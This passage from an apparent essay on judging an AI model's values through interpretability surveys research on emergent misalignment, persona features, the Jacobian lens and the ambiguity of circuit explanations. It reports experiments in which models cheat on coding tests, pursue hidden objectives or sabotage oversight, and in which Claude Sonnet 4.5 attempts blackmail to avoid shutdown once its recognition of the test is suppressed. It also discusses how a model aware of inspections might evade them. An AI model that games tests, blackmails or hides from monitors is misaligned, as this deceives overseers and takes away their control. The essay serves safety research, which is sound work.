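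Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because their causes always differ in some way. He thought that even the exploding cars would be informative. If a major manufacturer had sold cars with landmines for hubcaps, we should have less faith in companies' ability to notice obvious dangers. He also argued that if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, we would be less worried about AI, so what we actually observe should make us more worried.

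Pope answered that he could hardly imagine such a world, because it would contradict nearly everything he believed about how learning processes gain abilities. He accepted that evolution and AI development share some causes, but said that those causes play different roles in each. Mowshowitz agreed that if the human outcome was certain enough to happen anyway, there was no reason to cite it and people should discuss the mechanisms instead, but he did not think Pope had shown this.

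Their disagreement is therefore largely about how confident we can be that we have understood all the relevant mechanisms, and the evaluator faces the same question. Suppose the researchers' accounts show no proxy goal in either assistant, and she is 95% confident that each account covers everything that could produce one. Suppose also that an incomplete account would be no evidence either way, so she would fall back on the earlier starting figures of 40% for B and 5% for A. Her probability of a proxy goal is then 5% of 40%, or 2%, for B, and 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, for A. B is still eight times as likely as A to have one. Mowshowitz seems right that comparable cases keep some weight as long as such doubts remain, though Pope seems right that they would lose it if the doubts were gone.

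Pope also used the idea of screening off explicitly in replying to Mowshowitz, who had complained that on Pope's view everything depends on the details of training. Pope asked where else a system's alignment could come from. Programmers choose the data and conditions of training, which determine how the system turns out, so anyone who knows the data and conditions can disregard the programmers. Someone who believes in redundancy extends this reasoning to the weights and says that anyone who knows them can disregard the data and conditions.

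### From the weights to a reading of them

Most people already accept an everyday version of this inference. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, imagines a man called Arthur who hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from a teenage delinquent. Arthur reasonably believes the geologist and not the teenager. But suppose that both then present full technical arguments, that the arguments are equally good, and that Arthur checks the references. The geologist's reputation should now make little difference:

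P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

An expert's belief in a claim is usually a sign that good arguments for it exist, so the belief matters much less to someone who knows the arguments. Similarly, careful training is a sign of good weights, so it should not matter to someone who has the weights and understands them.

Yudkowsky's caveats also apply to the evaluator. Arthur has to understand the arguments, or they are "just impressive noises". He can also never fully stop relying on authority, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely give full technical arguments to audiences who can follow them, and that the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people tend to trust authority too much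 when they could partly judge the arguments themselves. Another commenter, writing 17 years later, warned of the opposite danger, that a person who has checked only part of an argument may miss a flaw that ruins it and still feel that she has understood. Researchers who can explain most of what B's network does could similarly miss a proxy goal in the part they can't explain.

The argument for redundancy therefore holds for someone who knows the weights completely and can work out what they imply. CoinRun and the three motives also show that the objective is a poor guide when used alone, but neither shows that inspections are accurate. To apply to the readings that researchers actually have, the argument must also assume that the reading already accounts for anything about B's values that B's training would give the evaluator reason to suspect. For a practical decision, it need only assume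 that whatever the reading leaves out is too unlikely or too minor to change what the evaluator should do.

Even the weaker premise is open to some doubt at present. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* reports that most existing methods for studying the character a model has acquired describe how it behaves in familiar situations, or explore its behavior in an ad hoc way, and do not look for evidence that could distinguish between possible motives. It adds that some motives may be impossible to describe in ordinary language. This criticism applies to one group of methods, not to all interpretability research. But an inspection could replace knowledge of B's gameable tests only if it could distinguish between motives that look alike in training. Researchers can find out whether a tool does this only by trying it on systems whose motives they already know.

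## What interpretability can establish about a model's values

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have trained to have a known trait. Experiments on model organisms, and a few on commercial models, give some idea of what inspectors could tell the evaluator about Assistant B.

### From a represented concept to a value

Suppose inspectors use a probe to find a pattern in B's activations that appears whenever automatic tests will check the program B is writing. The probe alone can't show that B uses this information, so they would have to alter the pattern and see whether B's programs change.

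Even if B stops printing expected answers when the inspectors suppress the pattern, they may have found only a habit that a test file triggers. If B values passing tests, the same pattern should also lead it to pass in other ways when it can't print the answers, such as by editing the tests, and should do so even in kinds of work that B never did in training. To establish this, the inspectors would have to vary the situation and intervene again in each new one.

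*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests with probes of an agent's activations. The agent coped well when researchers changed its task without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behavior. Probes could recover some of its beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead. The activations held more of the long-range plan before the agent reasoned about its move than afterwards, when they held mostly the next action. An inspector who looked only afterwards could easily have underestimated how far ahead the agent had planned.

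Barez and colleagues propose ways to measure whether a component causes a behavior:

necessity = 1 − (behavior with the component switched off ÷ normal behavior)

sufficiency = behavior with only that component working normally ÷ normal behavior

specificity = effect on this behavior ÷ total effect on this and other relevant behaviors

Suppose B prints expected answers in 40% of tasks, and in 10% once the inspectors switch off its "automatic test" feature. The feature's necessity is 0.75. If B still prints them in 20% of tasks when only that feature works normally, its sufficiency is 0.5. If switching the feature off also changes three unrelated behaviors by 10 percentage points each, its specificity is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. The feature clearly matters, but other parts of B contribute to the behavior, and the feature also affects unrelated behaviors.

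These measures make up one of five dimensions on which Barez and colleagues would judge an interpretability claim. The other four are whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it, how much of the behavior the components account for, whether the finding survives changes such as a new random seed or a rewording, and whether the explanation helps people predict or fix the model. Researchers apply most of these tests to a behavior they have already chosen, using prompts that elicit it. A component could therefore score well on all five and still implement only a narrow habit, unless the prompts cover situations in which a habit and a value would lead to different behavior.

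### Features for a villainous character

Jan Betley and colleagues found that *fine-tuning* a model (training it further on a smaller set of data) can make it broadly malicious, even when the data cover only one narrow task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This phenomenon is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues investigated what had changed inside the model.

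They first produced the same effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. To inspect the model's internals, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, then kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

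Wang and colleagues call the most powerful of these the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, especially those that tell the model to play a character. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and lowering it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Among the models they examined, the change in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones.

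This is strong evidence that the feature causes misaligned answers, and because the feature works across many topics, it looks more like a value than a habit of writing insecure code does. But steering with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. The steered model recommended more illegal acts but was no less accurate about facts, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature could reduce accuracy. No fine-tuned model's overall pattern of misbehavior matched the effect of a single feature. Most of the test questions were also requests for advice or opinions, so they reveal little about whether the model would pursue an outcome over many steps. The feature may therefore be closer to a role the model plays than to a goal, although a role the model kept up everywhere would count as a set of values under the definition used here.

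In one of their smaller experiments, which is especially relevant to B, they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but its toxic persona feature became more active, and it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on broader tests. Similarly, when they mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In both experiments, inspecting the internals revealed an effect of training that the main behavioral test had missed.

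Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their problem was fairly easy. They knew what misbehavior to look for, it was easy to provoke, and they could compare the model before and after a short, narrow period of training. When they ranked features by how they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But they don't know how well they could have identified the features that cause misbehavior without knowing what the misbehavior was. An inspector reading 100 descriptions would probably notice "toxic speech". If B had a feature for the output that a test expects, she might well pass over it, since any good programmer would need one.

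The finding seems to hold for other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with publicly available weights. Misalignment training strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. They could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model back almost to normal, by steering a single feature. They also searched a million web documents from a public training corpus for text related to these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Inspecting a model's internals may therefore reveal a villainous character that the model learned from stories long before a company trained it on bad medical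 advice. Someone who knew only about the medical training would have little reason to expect that character.

### Traces of the training itself

An inspection can also reveal what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, they computed

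difference = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning)

in the middle layer. They then inserted the difference into a prompt designed to make the model name whatever an activation represents. Although the passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to it at the most informative position. One of their model organisms had acquired a preference for cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers. Its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

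To check that they weren't reading too much into such lists, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. They used 33 model organisms, some trained to believe false facts, some to give harmful advice, and others to hide a secret word. With up to five prompts per model, the agent identified the broad objective for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Specific details were harder to recover. The agent with access to the internals scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

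These results support the case for redundancy. If the evaluator can work out from B's internals how the company trained it, she learns nothing new when the company tells her. The gameable tests might have left traces such as "test" and "expected output", and an inspector who found those traces would not need the company to mention the tests. The company's account would then be redundant, but the training would still be relevant to the evaluator's judgment. Gameable tests often produce a proxy goal, so she would still think one more likely in B, even though she had learned about the tests from its internals.

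Traces of a topic in a model's activations also do not necessarily reflect a value, since the model may only be slightly inclined to talk about that topic all the time. Minder and colleagues took the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested this way got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, so the difference had been helping them predict it. But two of the three got slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers conclude that the models had overfitted, keeping the topic constantly active because every training example shared it.

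The traces also seem to depend on narrow training. General chatbot training left little or no trace, and realistic training in a specialized field left weaker traces. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated passage for every ten fine-tuning examples, the traces shrank substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. In one model, the one-to-ten mix was enough to reduce the traces to the normal level, but that model also learned the false facts less well. If B's gameable tests were one part of long and varied training, they might leave no trace. Inspectors would also need a copy of B from before that training, so the company would have to tell them at least something about how it made B.

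### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a tool that does not need an earlier copy of the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. If someone slightly changes an activation in a middle layer, the change passes through the later layers and makes some words more likely, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gave them a table of numbers *J* for each layer. For an activation *h*, they compute

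word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

where *W* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for words, and "norm" and "softmax" rescale the numbers. The words with the highest scores are those that the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, even if it never says them in this one.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such representations to the small part of brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues claim that models use these representations for reasoning as well as speech, so an inspector can follow some of the reasoning that a model does not write down. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

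Researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which it has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As the model read about the affair, the lens returned words such as "leverage" and "scandal", and as it read about the shutdown, "threat" and "survival". The lens also returned "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words like these last two from the model's activations. Afterward, the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning 3% of the time, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

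Recognizing the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behavior, but not the only one. The model still refused to blackmail in the large majority of runs, typically on the grounds that it is wrong. This evidence is useful to the evaluator because the two assistants' identical behavior before release would mean less if she knew they had recognized the tests.

Another experiment shows that a model can represent a preference without acting on it. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options that reasonable people disagree about, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer themselves, giving the option it had rejected. The lens returned a capitalized "BUT", much more strongly than when the answer started with a factual error or the model's preferred option. Someone reading only the activations might have expected the model to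 object, but in 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had rejected.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Its developers had trained it to believe that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and to cater to these biases while hiding this. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words as the model began to answer, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older tool, which applies *W* directly to middle layers, found neither word in the model with the objective.

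The words appeared whatever the question, so they could come from a standing goal. But they could also be a trace of the subject the model was trained on, as in Minder and colleagues' experiments. It would help to remove the two representations and check whether the model stopped adding chocolate to recipes that don't need it.

A model organism that had learned to cheat on coding tasks raises a similar question. Its developers first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, then rewarded it on coding tasks, and then gave it safety training that only partly worked. Gurnee and colleagues examined a copy from each stage on 40 ordinary coding requests, including one for a function to check credit card numbers. When they made the answers begin with "I", words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked high for every copy, but were almost absent for a model without this training. The words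 were already common in the copy trained only on the documents, before any rewards for cheating. They became more common after the coding tasks and less common after the safety training. They may be an early sign of a disposition to cheat, or may partly reflect the content of the documents.

Their last experiment comes closer to showing that a value affects a model's behaviour. They took 10,000 partial transcripts of tasks by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and added a question to each asking it to reflect on its principles. They trained it only on the answers to this question, then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another, it had to play professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive,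 and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. After the training, the lens returned words like "honest" and "integrity", and removing those representations largely reversed the improvement. The representations therefore made the model more honest in situations where nobody had directly trained it to be honest. But the researchers knew which concepts to look for because they had just trained the model to express them.

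The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and "a goal of passing whatever tests there are" does not. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately, and that well-practiced misbehavior might not use these representations. B printed expected answers many times in training, so it might do so without activating any word that the lens could return.

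### Finding a goal and ruling one out

Most of these experiments found something, but B's inspectors found nothing, and it takes much more to justify trust on that basis. Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of transparency. *Best-case transparency* means researchers can understand a piece of the model that they choose, such as what one attention head does. *Worst-case transparency* means they can tell whether a property exists anywhere in the model.

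Finding one mechanism in B that works as a proxy goal would establish that B has a proxy goal, if the finding were well supported. Showing that B has no proxy goal requires ruling out every mechanism in B. Understanding a thousand attention heads is not enough if the goal could be in another. Checking every component separately is not enough either, because a goal might depend on several acting together. Twenty components can form more than a million combinations, and large models have far more than 20 components.

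Hubinger considers alignment mainly a worst-case property, because people need to know that no part of a model is dangerous, and showing that one part is safe does not establish this. He is particularly concerned about models that understand their training well enough to play along with it. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that developers can't simulate, and its deception could occur in parts they don't understand or in interactions among parts they do. If it knew about inspections, it could also try to avoid detection in a simple way, such as by rarely thinking about deception.

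Still, he believes that worst-case transparency is achievable, at least for models that aren't trying to evade the tools. Researchers could extend their understanding piece by piece until it covered a whole model and then check the property directly, though he expects there are easier ways. He also thinks they need to succeed only on the sorts of models that normal training would produce, not on every possible network. This makes their task much easier, but it means the guarantee depends partly on how the model was trained. Before relying on such a tool, the evaluator would need some reason to believe that B's training had been normal in the relevant sense. For instance, training that rewards a model for getting clean results on the tool would not qualify.

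An incomplete search is still worth something. Suppose a proxy goal would be in one place in an assistant, equally likely to be anywhere. Suppose also that the inspectors always recognize one in the parts they examine and never mistake anything else for one. If they examine a fraction *c* of the assistant, and the starting probability of a proxy goal is *p*, then after a clean reading it is

*p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

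With the earlier starting figures of 5% for A and 40% for B, this gives:

| Share of the assistant examined | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 32% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.7% |

Examining 30% of B would hardly change the evaluator's opinion of it, and B would remain much more likely than an uninspected A to have a proxy goal. The table may also overstate the value of finding no proxy goal, because tools tend to work best on the parts that are easiest to interpret, and proxy goals may be more common in the other parts.

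### How much current methods cover

Nobody knows what share of a large model researchers can explain. Barez and colleagues say only that existing methods account for a fraction of model behavior, and that it is unclear how much those methods' simplifications leave out. Estimating what is missing is hard because researchers would need to understand the computations they are trying to simplify.

The available measures of completeness can make a reading look more thorough than it is. One common measure replaces a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them and asks how much of the model's performance survives:

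loss recovery = (loss with reconstruction − loss with the layer disabled) ÷ (normal loss − loss with the layer disabled)

If the normal loss is 2.0, disabling the layer raises it to 6.0, and the reconstruction gives 2.4, then the loss recovery is 0.9. This score is an average over many texts. If B had a computation that mattered only when it detected that nobody would check its work, and this happened once in a million texts, a reconstruction that omitted the computation would score almost the same, so even a loss recovery of 0.999 would not rule out the omission.

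A safety team may also search the wrong features. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that selects the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behavior, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. The team would miss a feature that contributed to deception but had a harmless description. A sparse autoencoder may also reconstruct the model's activations differently from how the model produced them, so even a complete search of the autoencoder could miss something in the model.

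The computation required also limits coverage. Training one type of network that researchers use to trace circuits can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights, and Barez and colleagues consider it impractical for the largest models. Probes need much less computation but give only coarse information. Automating the work may help, as it did for Minder and colleagues. But Barez and colleagues also cite a study in which tools that describe activations in ordinary language gave AI investigators no clear advantage over questioning the model. The advantage that Minder and colleagues measured may therefore come largely from the strong traces that narrow training leaves.

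Inspections can still help find dangerous traits. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers detected from activations the sort of planted misbehavior that standard safety tests had missed. They advise stating exactly what an inspection covered. Inspectors could support the claim "we found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of importance scores", but "there is no deception circuit" goes well beyond their evidence. Barez and colleagues would also combine any such finding with behavioral and adversarial tests.

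Current readings therefore come closest to complete when the question is narrow and the inspectors know what they are looking for. If the inspectors report that B's toxic persona feature has become much more active, the evaluator learns of an actual change in B that she could only have suspected from knowing the tests were gameable. A report of "no sign of a proxy goal" leaves open much about the weights that bears on B's values. How much it should reassure her depends on how often the tools miss goals that models acquire in ordinary training, and she can't learn that rate from experiments with planted traits.

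## When the same internals fit several accounts of a model's values

Inspectors who had examined every weight in Assistant B would still have to work out what those weights do, and more than one account might fit. One inspector might conclude that B aims to pass tests. Another might conclude that B aims to do what users need but habitually prints expected answers whenever it sees a test file. If both accounts match everything the inspectors measured, the evaluator may be tempted to use B's training to choose between them.

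### A network small enough to search completely

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standards interpretability researchers use would single out one explanation of a network's behavior. They chose networks small enough that they could list and check the candidate explanations. In their main example, they trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons, and one output to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Each input was 0 or 1 with a little random noise.

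A network could build XOR out of simpler steps in many ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one is 0, and answer 1 if both checks succeed. Or it could check whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, and answer 1 if either check succeeds.

| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Not both are 1 | Only the left is 1 | Only the right is 1 | XOR |
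|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These methods always give the same output but compute different things along the way, so we might expect inspecting the network to show which one it uses.

Méloux and colleagues tried two search strategies. In *where-then-what*, researchers first look for a circuit that still gives the right output on every test input after they remove the rest of the network. They then interpret the circuit by assigning each neuron a logical step, such as "at least one is 1". An interpretation passes if each step's values correspond to its neuron's activations.

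In *what-then-where*, researchers start with an algorithm and look for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They test a candidate group by swapping activations. For example, they might run the network on 0, 0 and replace the activations of the group that supposedly holds "only the left is 1" with those from a run on 1, 0. If the group holds that result, the output should change from 0 to 1. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

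Eighty-five different circuits computed XOR perfectly under where-then-what, and each had 535.8 passing interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. This is an undercount, because the circuit search left out interpretations in which several neurons jointly hold one result. Under what-then-where, the researchers tried only two of the 56 algorithms they counted that a network of that depth could implement. They found 159 ways to place these two in the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each. Most of the explanations are incompatible with one another, because they involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons.

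When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with where-then-what, and from 8 to 3,700 with what-then-where. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

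However, networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks, so its explanations may be more constrained than these results suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but they think anyone who expects this should show why.

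Selecting for the smallest circuit also left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers should reject an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

They also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, use different basic quantities to describe a moving object but lead to the same predictions. But the evaluator could accept this reply only if every surviving account led to the same prediction about what B will do when nobody checks its work. Two circuits that give the same outputs for inputs of 0 and 1 may give different outputs for an input of 5. Similarly, an inspector who has only watched B on tasks with tests may have several accounts that lead to the same predictions for those tasks and different predictions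 for tasks without them.

### When the translation does the work

To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need a translation between the algorithm's intermediate results and the network's activations. If some translation makes interventions on the algorithm and on the network have matching effects, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated.

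They proved that any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs could all appear in one numbered list, as all possible texts could.
2. Different inputs always leave different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
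5. The network solves the task.

If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough translation can work out the input from them, calculate the algorithm's output, and choose new activations that lead to that output. The translation is then computing the algorithm itself, so inspectors learn nothing from a successful match about how the network does it. If "do what the user needs" and "pass the tests" called for the same outputs on every task the inspectors considered, they could show in this way that B implements either one.

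Sutter and colleagues also found such matches in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, and a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate result, which records the order of the names. With a flexible enough translation, they got perfect accuracy even from untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the experiment went further in this respect.

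The problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear translations. In these experiments, a linear translation could rotate or reflect a layer's activations but not bend or fold them, which fits the common assumption that features are directions. With this restriction, the 410-million-weight model came close to a perfect match only when fully trained, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

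But Sutter and colleagues don't think researchers can simply adopt the restriction, because there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Their own results inclined them to favor linear translations, but they could not formally justify this. In another experiment, a small network had to detect when two pairs of items either both matched or both failed to match. The intermediate results seemed much harder to recover from the third layer than from earlier ones when translations had to be linear, but the difference disappeared when flexible translations were allowed. So where an inspector thinks a computation happens can depend on which translations she allows.

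A linear search of B's internals could miss a proxy goal that B encodes non-linearly, but a very flexible search could seem to find the goal whether or not B has it.

Testing a translation on new material helps somewhat. Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible translation on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with different names. B's inspectors could likewise fit their account on some kinds of programming work and test it on others. An account that fails the test is probably an artifact of the translation, though one that passes could still be wrong about kinds of work they didn't try.

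Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They hold that a network has a single underlying explanation, which consists of its own computations on the representations it has learned. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer, which would rule out many circuits that merely give the right outputs. But Méloux and colleagues also required their interpretations to fit the activations, and thousands of them did. Even if only one explanation is correct, inspectors need some way to recognize it, and how well an explanation seems to match the activations will depend on how inspectors translate between the two.

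### Telling a goal from the way an agent pursues it

Suppose the inspectors did settle on one algorithm for B. They would still have to decide which part of it is B's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for people. They imagined an observer who knows a person's *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, and who wants to know what the person values. The observer has to split the policy into a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases:

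planner(reward function) = policy

Every reward function fits every policy a person could have, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy anyway. Watching the person in more situations would not help, since the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest split. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function, and they show that it can't tell a goal from its opposite. Imagine that B only ever faces two situations, with two possible actions in each:

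| Situation | Action | Value to an agent that wants high scores | Value to an agent that wants low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Print the expected answers | 1 | −1 |
| Automatic tests | Write a working program | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Human reviewers | Print the expected answers | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Human reviewers | Write a working program | 0.9 | −0.9 |

Two agents with opposite goals can always act the same way. A rational agent that wants high scores picks the action it values most. It prints answers for automatic tests (valued at 1, against 0.6 for writing a working program) and writes a working program for human reviewers (0.9, against −0.8 for printing answers). An *anti-rational* agent always picks the action it values least. If it wants low scores, the sign of each value flips and it makes the same choices, printing answers for automatic tests (−1, against −0.6) and writing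 a working program for human reviewers (−0.9, against 0.8).

This works for any planner. If "−planner" treats each reward function the way the original planner would treat its negative, then

(−planner)(−reward function) = planner(reward function)

The two descriptions differ by a couple of minus signs, so neither is noticeably simpler than the other.

Some very simple splits are absurd. We could say that B has no goal and just follows the rule "print answers for tests and write programs for people", or that B is perfectly rational and values only taking whatever action it actually takes. Applied to people, these descriptions are about as short as any that fit. A realistic account would be longer because it would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

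The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express operations like the minus signs briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts of people are complex, but they do not prove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behavior, which observation alone cannot supply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites their result as a drawback of inferring goals from human demonstrations, one way developers teach AI systems.

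### What the internals settle

B's inspectors can see more than its policy, which removes much of the ambiguity. If they find one component that assigns 1 to printing answers and 0.6 to writing a program, and another that picks the action with the highest number, B is not an anti-rational agent that wants low scores. If they find only a direct connection from test files to printing answers, with no comparison of alternatives, B may have only a habit.

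But suppose the inspectors find that B assigns −1 and −0.6 to two options and picks the option with the lower number. They could describe B as an anti-rational agent that wants low scores, or as a rational agent that minimizes costs. Programmers treat maximizing a reward and minimizing its negative as the same task. The weights determine the numbers and how B picks between them, but not whether to call the numbers rewards or costs. The inspectors could also draw the line between goal and planner in different places, since a minus sign between two components could belong to either.

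This remaining ambiguity doesn't matter to the evaluator. Both descriptions refer to the same causes, which steer B towards high scores, and that steering is what counts under the definition of values used here. The choice of description would matter to someone trying to satisfy B's preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with AI systems that try to satisfy people's preferences. They cite a proof that if an AI has no idea which reward function is right, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

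The evaluator should worry more about accounts that predict different behavior in situations nobody has tried. For example, if B could pass the tests only by editing them, it might do so if it had a goal of passing tests, but not if it just had a habit of printing expected answers. In principle, the weights determine which prediction is right, but inspectors may be unable to work that out from them.

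If two accounts of B's values agree about all of B's internal causes and everything B would ever do, they differ only in wording, and B's training is not evidence for either (except on theories in which a system's history helps determine what its values are). If the accounts disagree about what B would do in some situation, its training can be evidence, because the inspectors have not yet worked out from the weights what B would do there.

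### Whether the training objective can break a tie

The best general argument for consulting the objective comes from neuroscience. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a network is much easier to understand through its objective, learning rule and architecture than through its trained weights. It takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognize objects, and a programmer can explain all of them. After training, the network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew no one who felt they understood how it tells a cat from a dog. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains learn before describing what each brain has learned.

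Lillicrap and Kording think the difference depends on how far we can compress what a system does. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go at that level. A system that can deal with the everyday world has to store many unrelated facts, such as that balloons can be rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and no short description could include them all. Researchers who tried to shrink networks that classify photographs could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. The objective, learning rule and architecture fit on a few pages and, according to Lillicrap and Kording, are far more useful to someone who wants to change the system.

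An inspector with two accounts of B could use this argument to pick the one that fits B's training objective. The tests rewarded printing expected answers, so B aims to pass tests. This account is short, explains B's behavior, and implies that the developers should fix the tests.

However, Lillicrap and Kording are writing about what people can understand and use, not about what a system values. They also say that most of the information in a trained network comes from the world through its training data. If so, the objective alone doesn't specify most of what the network learned, which could easily include its values. They allow that researchers may eventually find compact descriptions of trained networks. The persona features described earlier are at least a small step towards this, since one feature could explain misaligned answers on many topics.

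Another objection is that the tie-break is circular. The evaluator wants to know whether B learned to pursue what its training rewarded, and an inspector who picks an account by assuming that it did has assumed the answer. This rule would have picked the wrong goal for the CoinRun agent, which was rewarded only for coins but learned to run to the right.

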